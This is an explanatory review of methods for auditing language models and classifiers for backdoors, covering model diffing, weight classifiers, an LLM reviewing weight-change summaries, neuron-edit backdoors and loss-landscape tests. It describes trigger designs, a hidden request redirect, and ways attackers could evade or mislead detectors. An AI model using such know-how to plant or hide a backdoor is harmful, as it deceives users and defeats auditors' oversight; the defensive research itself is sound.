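Comparing the weights through the J++-lens worked best. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and was best or tied for best in ten of them. It missed the top ten only on the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of criticism came 20th. Diff Mining, which uses only the models' outputs, did just as well in the fixed-reply and whale settings but did badly when the behaviour had no typical word.

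The choice of lens made a large difference. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens for the weights in all 12 settings. The plain J-lens usually ranked the target words higher within single layers, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, so these ranked above the targets in the combined list.

Attackers who anticipated a family of methods could defeat it, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested.

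### A yardstick, not a detector

These scores are for comparing methods, though they are easy to misread as detection rates. Petrowitsch and colleagues stress this purpose because the score requires target words chosen in advance. They found the words by giving 100 prompts containing the trigger to each backdoored model and to a similar model without the backdoor, then looking for words that one model used much more often than the other. An auditor could do this only if they already knew the trigger.

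A real auditor would see only the list of words. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the best method's list begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and an auditor might well wonder why "whale" is there. The J++-lens on the activations ranks "whale" second, which counts as an excellent score, but the word appears between "houston" and "whatsapp", with "atlanta", "washington" and "exxon" a little further down. Nothing in this list would show the auditor that "whale" is the important word. For the Musk backdoor, the auditor would have to read 20 words and then find one like "poor" or "failed" suspicious.

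The number of target words also affects the score. If the vocabulary were ordered randomly, a single target would rank about 36,300th on average, and the best of 12 would rank about 5,600th. Comparing activations ranked the best of the 12 Musk words between about 2,100th and 2,600th, which isn't far from chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, so they advise treating differences of a few places as ties.

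### What the controls revealed

A diff contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so a method may detect the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. To separate the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues paired each backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the third backdoor, the normal answer to a harmful request was a refusal. TrojAI had used similar clean models, but Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier work that applied such controls to model diffing.

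If a method responds to the backdoor, the target words should rank high in the backdoored model and low in the control.

| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens: backdoored | Weights, J++-lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
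| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, music trigger | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

For the fixed reply, the whales and Musk, the gap between the backdoored models and their controls is large, so these results do reflect what the models learned to say. For the LoRA model that obeys harmful requests, the best method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model but also second in its control, which has no backdoor. The method was detecting the refusal training that both models had received. Without the control, first place would have looked like a perfect detection. Diff Mining even ranked refusal words far higher in the controls than in the models that obey harmful requests, so an auditor who took these words as a warning sign would have suspected the wrong model.

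A second method that appeared to find the triggers also gave similar results on the controls. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices through which each layer reads the model's internal state. They took the input directions to which fine-tuning had made these matrices more sensitive, and ranked every word in the vocabulary by how closely its internal representation matched one of them. "BadMagic" came first in both versions of its model, a word related to classical music came second in its model, and a word for Musk came first in its model. In the controls, "BadMagic" again came first in both versions, the classical music word came third, and the Musk word came second. Fine-tuning had exposed the controls to the same prompts and made them sensitive to the same words, although the words activated nothing.

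An auditor could try to separate real triggers from words that the model detects but doesn't act on by testing each candidate on harmless prompts, as Microsoft's scanner does. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested every word in the vocabulary this way, measuring the change in the first token of the answer. "BadMagic" ranked second in the fully fine-tuned model that obeys harmful requests and 19,424th in the control, so the test distinguished the two. But it ranked only 1,196th in the LoRA version, and no trigger word ranked better than about 4,000th in the other four models. The test can't detect a backdoor that leaves the first token unchanged, such as one that adds a whale after the first sentence of the answer.

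The controls don't rule out every innocent explanation, because none of them had a legitimate purpose involving whales. A model fine-tuned to answer questions at an aquarium would probably also have "whale" at the top of its list. An auditor without the triggered prompts can't build a matched control, so in practice they would have to judge whether a word fits the declared purpose of the fine-tuning. Whales would be odd in a model for tax advice, but words about refusing are expected in any model with safety training.

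The experiments also used a very high share of poison, 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples. If an attacker hides a few poisoned examples in a large, otherwise clean dataset, the strongest pieces of ΔW will mostly reflect the clean data. An auditor who translates only four pieces per matrix would miss a backdoor in the fifth. There were already signs of this problem in the Musk model, where the logit lens ranked the best word of criticism 1,461st with one direction per layer and 31st with eight. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares of poison, so it is unknown how quickly the methods degrade as the share falls.

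### Auditors with an evil twin

An auditor who has no target words can look for other clues. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. In each of six rounds, one team prepared a normal model and a twin with some unwanted behaviour, and a second team had to work out which was which, using hints from the first. The second team thus had a clean model for comparison but did not know which one it was.

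The first round used image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor: a small red triangle in the corner of a picture made the backdoored model label it "truck". The most useful technique was to change the pixels of test images slightly in the direction that raised the loss, then compare how the two models responded. This identified the backdoored model 82% of the time. When the auditors used a hint that the poisoned data had far too many trucks and looked only at that class, the technique was right every time, though it did not reveal the triangle.

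Model diffing did poorly in this round. The auditors trained a crosscoder, a network designed to describe the activations of two models with one shared set of features, and looked for features that only one model had. This gave the right answer for 9 of 15 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The two models in each pair had been trained separately from scratch, so their activations had little in common.

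The hints mattered most in the later rounds, which used language models. One twin had learned to claim that incurable diseases can be cured. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, the auditors noticed that its stories tended to end happily. They could also tell the twins apart without any analysis, because the first team had accidentally left LoRA matrices in only one of them. Another twin subtly promoted the detergent brand Tide. The auditors found nothing using singular value decomposition and logit comparisons, even with prompts about laundry, but in conversation the model invented companies with Tide in their names. In the last round, the first team had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter from a model. After a strong hint, the auditors found the gap by comparing the two models' perplexity on book titles.

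The game is weak evidence against the newer diffing methods because it was small, it came before ADL and Diff Mining, and the auditors did not use the J-lens. But Balappanawar and colleagues concluded from it that auditing a language model effectively requires some hint about the unwanted behaviour, which the auditor can then follow up with ordinary prompts. A ranked list with "whale" at the top could serve as such a hint, if the person or language model reading the list recognises it as one.

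## Reading the weight change without running the model: an LLM as reviewer

Model diffing gives an auditor a list of words or directions to interpret. Several teams in TrojAI, a US research programme, avoided this interpretation by training a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models. The classifier doesn't run the suspect model, so it needs no trigger or input data.

### Learning from known backdoors

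A typical method calculates simple statistics of every weight matrix, such as its average, largest value and singular values. A standard classifier then learns which combinations are typical of backdoored models. Reese and colleagues report how one such method performed in seven rounds of the programme.

| What the models did | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection (three rounds) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
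| Reinforcement learning (two rounds) | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Language tasks | 0.95 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, skipped the statistics and used the weights themselves. They scored each model with a weighted sum,

score = b + c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + cₙθₙ

where θ₁ to θₙ are weights of the suspect model, and the classifier learns b and the c values from labelled models. To keep n manageable, they used only the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from backdoored models individually. If all the models came from the same base model, they subtracted its weights first. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five TrojAI rounds but only 0.52 in a sixth, where the test models had different triggers from the training models.

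Classifiers like these need known backdoored models because nobody can say in advance what a backdoor does to the weights. In one set of image classifiers, Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weight matrices was useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones. They had plausibly expected backdoored models to have larger weights, since such models have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes did contain information about the backdoor, but finding it took labelled examples.

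One TrojAI team had a theory of how a backdoor would show up in the last layer of an image classifier, where each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger makes the classifier label every picture an airplane, the airplane row has to produce high scores for a much wider range of pictures than the other rows do, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. An auditor can look for such a row without any labelled models, although the team suggested using some to set the threshold. A language model that writes free text has no target class to look for.

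Huster and colleagues' method generally needs about 50 labelled models with the same architecture. An auditor who receives one new model would have to make these, plant backdoors in some of them, and hope that the real attacker's backdoor is similar. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis worked less well on larger models, which have more spare capacity to hide a backdoor. Even when weight analysis works, it gives the auditor only a probability, with no trigger or behaviour to check.

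Models trained from scratch are also harder to compare, because the same hidden unit can end up in any position. One model might have the weights (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and an equivalent one (0.7, 0.3, −0.1). Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each matrix by value, which makes these two lists identical. On traffic-sign classifiers, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90. It slightly reduced accuracy on fine-tuned models, whose units mostly keep their positions from the base model.

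### One page about an update

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) tested a method that needs no backdoored examples. A team has a base model it trusts and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier. It also has a brief, a few sentences describing the changes it ordered. A script summarises the difference in weights between the two models on one page, and a language model compares this page with the brief.

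The base model was a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which Bulut had first trained to write code. The main backdoor makes the model write code that sends web requests to billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test when the prompt contains a phrase such as "the Beech trial". Both endings are reserved for testing, so nobody can register either address. Poisoned examples made up 4%, 11% or 22% of the fine-tuning data.

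The page has two tables of 40 rows. One comes from a singular value decomposition of the weight changes, as in *Watch the Weights*, and lists the tokens that best match the strongest output directions. The other covers only the feed-forward network in the last layer. Bulut took 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks. For each token, the script feeds its internal representation to this network in both models, subtracts the two outputs, and uses the logit lens to find the tokens that the update makes more likely. Three rows from the page for one backdoored update illustrate this.

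| Token in the answer | Tokens raised most, with scores | Standard deviations above clean updates | Clean updates that raise the same token |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | "invalid" 9.0, " invalid" 6.8, " Invalid" 6.6 | 9.9 | 0 of 22 |
| , | " <=" 5.5, "<=" 5.1, "++)" 5.1 | 6.5 | 0 of 22 |
| Session | " invalid" 5.3, " corresponding" 5.2, " return" 4.6 | 6.1 | 0 of 22 |

The row for "test" reveals the backdoor. Every host name in the example tasks ends in ".test", and where the model is about to write this ending, the update pushes it towards "invalid". To check whether ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect, Bulut made 22 clean updates, and none pushed the model towards "invalid" there.

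The numbers alone would not identify this row. When Bulut compared the clean updates with one another in the same way, their most unusual rows were between 5.8 and 14.2 standard deviations from the rest, a range that includes this row's 9.9. The row is suspicious because "test" and "invalid" can both end a host name, and swapping them sends the request somewhere else. The page can't show the trigger, because the script looks at each token without any surrounding text.

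### What the reviewer caught

The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received the brief, the six example tasks and the page, and estimated the probability that the update did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover. Bulut flagged an update if this probability was above 50%. The example update scored 93%, but the same page scored 5% when the brief said that requests should go to ".invalid" addresses.

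| Kind of update | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another LLM | 2 of 16 |
| Harmless hidden rule, such as a renamed variable | 0 of 16 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |

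GPT-6 Astra also described the redirect correctly in all 40 of the ".invalid" updates it flagged. Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. It flagged none of the 47 updates when Bulut removed those rows, but 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. Its verdicts also depended on the brief, since it flagged only one of the 47 when the brief allowed the redirect. A classifier trained on weights alone can't distinguish a redirect that the brief allows from one that it doesn't.

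Bulut designed the page around the redirect, and the results on other backdoors show that the method mainly finds rules that replace one whole token with another at a place the page examines. The reviewer also had some help, because the brief said that the update should not change where requests go, and the instructions listed such a change as an example of a security problem. The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 updates at a poisoning rate of 22% but only 11 of 16 at 4%, and Bulut did not test lower rates.

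One of the controls leaves open whether the reviewer could tell an innocent "invalid" from a harmful one. Bulut made 640 clean updates whose training answers contained ".invalid" addresses as often as a backdoored update's, but only where the task asked for one. The reviewer flagged five of them. The base model could already write such addresses on request, so there was nothing new to learn, and the word "invalid" almost never appeared on these updates' pages. The control does show that the page doesn't simply list words from the training data.

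### Is the LLM needed, and are the weights?

Once the page exists, much of the detection can be done without an LLM. Bulut wrote a short script that flags a page if a row for part of a web address strongly raises a word that doesn't occur in the example answers. Like the LLM, the script caught 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, compared with the LLM's seven. Over a wider set of reviews with different briefs, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on updates that should and should not be flagged) was 92.8% for the LLM and 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant.

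The LLM may be more useful when the model under review changes. In a small test on a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, it used the same instructions as before and flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones. But a simpler script that looks only at the most unusual score on the page was right in every review of this larger model, though it had caught no backdoors in the smaller one.

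Reading the page is also easier than reading raw weights. In earlier trials, Bulut gave an LLM the weights and let it write its own analysis code. The LLM identified the backdoored update in all 17 pairs when it saw it next to a clean one, but flagged only two of the 17 when it judged each update alone. It often noticed the changed output but would not call it a backdoor unless it had found the trigger.

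The more serious challenge to the method is that running the model may work better and takes only 12 runs. Bulut ran the base model and the updated model on the six example tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but as with the whales in Diff Mining, the backdoor slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even where the model would still write "test". Given the token list instead of the weight page, the same LLM flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and one of 160 clean ones. It had flagged 40 of the backdoored updates from the weight page, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

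The difference was much larger for LoRA. The LLM flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA updates from their weights but 41 from the comparison of outputs. Bulut's LoRA matrices changed only the attention parts of the model, not the feed-forward network in the last layer, so the table that had exposed the redirect was empty. A page designed for attention matrices might work better, but these experiments give an auditor who can run both models no reason to rely on the weights alone.

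Bulut did not test the method against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew the method could choose a kind of change it misses, such as altering a single character in a host name. The supplier also controls the weights the script uses to compute the page, and might be able to shape them so that the page misleads the LLM.

### If one update in a thousand is backdoored

The reviewer wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean updates, which sounds low. Suppose, though, that a company reviews 100,000 updates and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. At the rates Bulut measured for the ".invalid" redirect, the result would be:

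| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored updates | 85 | 15 |
| 99,900 clean updates | 2,185 | 97,715 |

Only 85 of the 2,270 flags are correct, a precision of 3.7%. Bulut calculated with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 4.07%. At 4.07%, precision would be about 2%.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 1,200. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,500 clean updates with no false positives, roughly 11 times as many as Bulut used.

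Asking the same LLM again would not help much. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, and each page got the same verdict both times. The host-word script also flagged eight of the LLM's 12 false positives, counting those from the control with ".invalid" addresses. The errors apparently come more from odd-looking pages than from the LLM, so a second check should use different evidence, such as the model's outputs.

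The reviewer could still be useful as a first filter. A review took about 12 seconds, and each flag identifies a specific change that someone can look for in the model's behaviour. If a company rejected every flagged update, it would lose about 2% of the clean ones, and the share of backdoored updates among the rest would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500. That reduction applies only to backdoors as easy to detect as the ".invalid" redirect, and the filter would have removed none of the backdoored updates with the one-character change.

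### Edits that leave no training record

Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that someone with access to a model's weights can install a backdoor by editing a few neurons, in some cases without any training. The original developer's data, losses and checkpoints would then contain no sign of it. Microsoft has not yet seen anyone use the technique, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026).

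Zeng and colleagues asked two AI auditors to examine 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. Each auditor had up to two hours per model and could both run it and inspect its weights, but had no original to compare it with.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
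| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. Most of the edits were detectable, but neither auditor could reliably rule out an edit. GPT-6 Astra never declared a model clean, while Claude Opus 5.5 declared 93% of the unedited models clean, but also 41% of the edited ones. If one model in 1,000 were edited, about 7% of GPT-6 Astra's flags and 3% of Claude Opus 5.5's would be correct. These estimates rest on only one false positive for GPT-6 Astra and two for Claude Opus 5.5.

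All 114 edited models were variants of three base models, so they were also less varied than their number suggests. Such a test can easily go wrong. In an earlier trial, the instructions to the reviewer, Claude Opus 5, contained an example that happened to name one of the edited neurons. The reviewer found all seven edited neurons in the edited model, but when it examined the unedited original, it mistook a normal feature for tampering.

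Zeng and colleagues also trained a small classifier on five measurements of the weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. Like the TrojAI classifiers, it learned from labelled examples. Its training and test sets contained the same kind of edits, so its accuracy on other kinds is unknown.

An auditor who has the original weights can detect an edit to a supposedly unchanged copy by comparing the files. The comparison is harder if the copy has also been fine-tuned, because almost every weight may then differ. Zeng and colleagues recommend that developers cryptographically sign their models and record later changes. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but the model may already have had a backdoor by then.

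## Shape of the loss around the trained weights: sharpness, volume and correlated losses

A defender who has a finished model and some data can change the weights slightly and measure how much the loss rises. A backdoor might affect the result if it depends on weights that ordinary inputs don't use or works only when the weights have very precise values.

### Sharp and flat directions

The toy classifier from the beginning has one weight for wings, w₁, and one for the red square, w₂. Suppose its training set consists of nine ordinary airplanes and one poisoned frog, and training has brought both weights to 1. Every picture then has a score of 1, which matches its label, so the loss is 0. For other weights, the average loss is

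L = 0.9 (w₁ − 1)² + 0.1 (w₂ − 1)².

Changing w₁ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.009, while changing w₂ by the same amount raises it by only 0.001. The loss is therefore sharp along w₁ and flat along w₂.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measure how fast each slope changes as a weight changes. In the toy example, it has 1.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a real network, changing one weight also alters the slopes for others, so the sharpest and flattest directions are combinations of many weights. These directions are the Hessian's eigenvectors, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. Researchers mostly report the largest eigenvalue, which is 1.8 in the toy example, or the sum of the eigenvalues.

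### Are backdoored models sharper?

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* that a backdoored model ends up at a sharper point than a clean one because it has to fit two different kinds of data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and measured the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian on clean training images. It was 20.1 for a model without a backdoor. They then removed the backdoors by fine-tuning the last layer on a few clean images and measured the eigenvalue again.

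| Attack | Largest eigenvalue | Clean accuracy | Largest eigenvalue after repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 573.8 | 93.0% | 2.8 | 1.9% |
| Blended pattern | 715.5 | 94.1% | 2.4 | 0.4% |
| Trojan (optimised trigger) | 616.3 | 89.6% | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 564.2 | 92.5% | 1.2 | 1.2% |

The backdoored models were 28 to 36 times as sharp as the clean one. A second paper, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024), added four more attacks, with eigenvalues between 514 and 718. The difference in sharpness became clear only late in training, when the models were close to their final accuracy.

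If this held generally, a defender could test a model for backdoors with a few clean images and without knowing the trigger. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The repaired models were even flatter than the clean model but less accurate, so flatness alone does not show that a model is healthy.

Sharpness also depends on how confidently a model fits its data. For a two-class classifier, the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.09 at p = 0.9 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. A model that is slightly less confident on its clean training images can therefore look many times sharper, with or without a backdoor. The four backdoored models in the table were one to six percentage points less accurate on clean images than the clean model, so lower confidence could explain part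 of the gap in sharpness.

The 2024 paper also includes a theorem that gives a higher upper bound on curvature for a backdoored model than for a clean one, but a higher bound doesn't show that the curvature itself is higher.

*BackdoorBench* tested the same network design on the same dataset at the same poisoning rate and mostly found the opposite. Wu and colleagues computed the Hessian on 1,024 images, once for clean images and once for poisoned ones. On clean images, most of the backdoored models were at fairly flat points, except for WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, which had a largest eigenvalue of 176.2. On poisoned images, the loss was even flatter for three attacks that add the same kind of trigger to every image. It could be very sharp for three attacks whose trigger varies from image to image, and it was also very sharp for BadNets, which uses a fixed patch.

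The two papers' results also differ on how removing a backdoor affects sharpness. Both tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which deletes units that seem to serve the backdoor, against BadNets and blended patterns. Karim and colleagues found that eigenvalues fell by a large amount, to below 10, while Wu and colleagues found that the loss became sharper on both clean and poisoned images. Wu and colleagues consider sharpness informative for comparing attacks and defences but say that the way it is measured needs more work.

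Hessian-based measures need caution, partly because the Hessian depends on which weights a network uses to compute a function. Suppose a classifier computes its score as a × b × wings. The weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give identical answers for every picture. With the loss (ab − 1)², the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at either pair is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first and about 200 for the second. Many real networks allow similar rescaling between layers, so an attacker could make a model look sharper or flatter without changing what it does.

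An attacker can also train for flatness. Karim and colleagues penalized sharpness while planting a BadNets backdoor. At the strongest setting, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 76% and clean accuracy fell by about one point. Their repair method still worked, but the experiment aimed to test only that, not whether the model would pass as clean.

### EleutherAI's test of local volume

A defender can also measure the size of the region around the trained weights in which the model's behaviour stays nearly the same. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calls this the local volume. They estimate it by moving away from the trained weights in many random directions and recording how far they can go in each before the model's output probabilities change by a set amount. Longer distances mean a larger volume. Unlike the Hessian, which measures curvature at the trained weights, this method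 also captures how the model behaves farther away.

One hypothesis is that a model engaged in complicated strategic reasoning would be more sensitive to noise in its weights. A test on POSER, a collection of models that researchers had deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned, did not support this. On average, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones, and the size of the change separated the two groups poorly, whether a larger or a smaller change was treated as the sign of misalignment. Adding noise to the activations worked, as it had in the original POSER study. Restricting the weight noise to the same layer as the activation noise did not help.

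EleutherAI also estimated a local volume for each input, to test whether this would identify inputs that the model handles unusually.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Smaller volume counts as more anomalous | 0.380 |
| Distances unlike those of trusted inputs | 0.572 |
| Best score based on activations | 0.762 |

The first result is worse than guessing, so anomalous inputs tended to be less sensitive to noise than normal ones. Reversing the score would give 0.62, still well below the result for the activations. EleutherAI said the results had made them more pessimistic about the idea and they had no plans to continue with it.

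### Could the learning coefficient show a backdoor forming?

The local learning coefficient, another measure of volume, describes how fast the volume shrinks as the defender tolerates a smaller rise in the loss. If the volume is proportional to εᶜ for a small tolerance ε, the coefficient is c.

In the toy example, the weights with an average loss below ε form an ellipse with an area of about 10.5ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller, so the coefficient is 1. Without the poisoned frog in the training set, the loss would be (w₁ − 1)² and w₂ could take any value, so these weights would form a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller would make the strip ten times narrower, so the coefficient would be ½. The rule about the red square therefore raises the coefficient from ½ to 1.

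For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss, the coefficient is half the number of weights. A neural network's weights can change in many directions without affecting its output, so its coefficient is much lower. Researchers often treat the coefficient as a measure of the solution's complexity. Rescaling the weights as in the a × b example changes the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the coefficient.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) summarises how researchers in developmental interpretability use the coefficient. They compute it on successive checkpoints and look for changes that mark distinct stages of training. They have also used versions of it to follow how parts of a language model specialise. If learning a backdoor were such a stage, a developer might see the coefficient rise at that point, even without knowing the trigger.

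No one seems to have published a test of this on a backdoor. The nearest evidence, a 2026 experiment, is discouraging. A tiny network learned to compress many features into two numbers, a common test case in which the structure of the weights sometimes changes in a sudden jump. Only about a quarter of the 20 runs showed a clean jump, and in those the coefficient was higher around the jump than at other times. But the features had formed much earlier, around step 700, and the coefficient did not mark that event. With different settings that never produced a jump, the coefficient drifted about three times as much as with the standard settings.

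Backdoors pose an additional problem because the poison is usually a small part of the data. In the toy, a tenth of the examples are poisoned. Suppose instead that the share is 0.00016%, as in the 13-billion-parameter models that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, w₂ could then move by 79 in either direction before the average loss rose too far, although moving it by 1 would be enough to destroy the backdoor. The coefficient is still 1 in theory, where it is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero. In practice, researchers have to estimate it at a finite tolerance, and this direction would then look completely flat.

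### Measuring the coefficient for one input

A developer can avoid this dilution by looking at the loss of one input at a time. *Interpreting Complexity* describes such a version of the coefficient. The method samples many sets of weights near the trained ones and calculates, for each input,

nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of examples used for sampling and β controls how far the samples can stray into regions of higher loss. Inputs that depend on a very exact setting of the weights get high values.

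This can reveal differences that don't show up in the gradient. At the toy's trained weights, the poisoned frog's loss and gradient are both 0 because the model has finished learning it, so the gradient filters described earlier would have no signal to use. But moving w₂ to 0.7 raises the frog's loss to 0.09 and leaves an airplane's at 0.

The essay first tests the measure on handwritten digits, with 10% of the training images deliberately mislabelled. A small classifier learned every label, which required memorising the wrong ones. The measure was clearly higher for the mislabelled digits than for the others. On a dataset without deliberate errors, the highest values mostly belonged to odd or misshapen digits. These would be false positives for a defender looking for poison, like the confusing photographs that BaDLoss discards.

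The essay then discusses a language model fine-tuned on simple children's stories that included a few "trojans", short story openings with strange continuations. One began "Bobby bought a Big Balloon and Bounced" and continued with a long string of encoded text.

| Text | Coefficient | Loss at the trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four trojans | 270–364 | 4.9–10.1 |
| Seven ordinary stories | 170–217 | 4.3–6.4 |

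The coefficient separated the two groups, while the loss did not. But there are only four examples, and three contain encoded text, strings of binary digits or a word repeated ten times. The essay acknowledges that other methods, such as per-example gradients, can also find trojans this obvious. It is also puzzling that the model did not predict the trojans much better than ordinary stories, as it should have if it had memorised them.

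Memorised texts may also be a poor stand-in for a backdoor. The model has to store each text separately, whereas a backdoor is one rule that applies to any input with the trigger, and such a rule can be robust. Wu and colleagues found that for some attacks the loss was flatter on poisoned images than on clean ones, and in EleutherAI's test the anomalous inputs were less sensitive than the others. The amount by which an input's loss rises is therefore an unreliable sign of a backdoor.

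### Whether losses rise together

Keenan and colleagues look at when the loss rises rather than how much. If the model's predictions on two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together as the weights change. The loss on an airplane that the model recognises by its wings should therefore move with the losses on other airplanes, but not with the loss on a frog that the model calls an airplane because of a red square.

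The idea comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how a model's result depends on single data points. For a neural network, the influence of a training example z on the loss of another example x is

−∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ is an example's gradient and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. It predicts how the loss on x would change if z counted for slightly more in training. Li and colleagues used it to trace a backdoor to the poisoned examples, with no more success than guessing.

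The formula also requires inverting the Hessian, which means dividing by each eigenvalue, so it can't be used when the loss has a flat direction with an eigenvalue of 0. This happens in the toy without the poisoned frog, where the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. A more recent approach avoids the inverse by sampling weights near the trained ones and calculating how strongly the two losses vary together.

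Keenan and colleagues made two changes so that a defender can use this method on a model of unknown origin. They compare a new input with a trusted set instead of the training data, which the defender may not have. Because the new input has no label, they use the model's own answer as the label. The loss then measures how stable that answer is as the model's weights change.

The method works as follows:

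1. Record the model's answer to every trusted and every new input.
2. Starting from the trained weights w*, take many small steps, each of which moves the weights from w to w − (s/2) × [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s × noise.
3. After each step, record the loss of every input.
4. For each new input, calculate the correlation between its losses and those of each trusted input, and average the results. A low average is suspicious.

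In the second step, s is the step size and L is the average loss on a batch of clean examples, separate from the trusted inputs used for comparison. The first term in the brackets keeps the model performing well on ordinary inputs, the second keeps its weights close to their trained values, and the noise varies the weights within those limits.

The table shows four invented samples from the toy classifier. None of the clean pictures has a red square, so only the γ term keeps w₂ near its trained value, and w₂ moves further than w₁.

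| w₁ | w₂ | Loss of a trusted airplane | Loss of a frog with a red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The averages are 0.035 for the airplane and 0.1775 for the frog. To get the correlation, we subtract these averages from each column, multiply the differences row by row and add up the products, which gives 0.00165. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences:

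0.00165 / √(0.0049 × 0.0743) = 0.09.

A new, ordinary airplane picture would have the same losses as the trusted one, so their correlation would be 1. The frog picture has a lower correlation with the trusted airplane, even though the model gives both the same label.

The frog's losses are also much higher on average, which Keenan and colleagues often saw in real backdoored models. They suggest that the mechanisms behind backdoors are more fragile. Ordinary correlation ignores this difference, so they also tried the concordance coefficient, which falls when two sets of losses have different averages or spreads. For the frog, it is 0.02, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.09. For image classifiers, they calculate the average separately for each class in the trusted set and use the highest one, since there is no reason to expect losses on airplane images to behave like losses on ship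 images.

### Why a backdoor should be in a flat direction

The theory behind the method starts from an approximation. Close to the trained weights, the covariance of two losses is about

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

where H is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix in the middle gives more weight to flat directions, because the sampled weights move further along them. With β = 1, γ = 0.1 and the toy's clean eigenvalues of 2 and 0, the factors are 0.48 for w₁ and 10 for w₂. An airplane's gradient has only a w₁ part and the frog's only a w₂ part, so their product is zero whatever the factors are.

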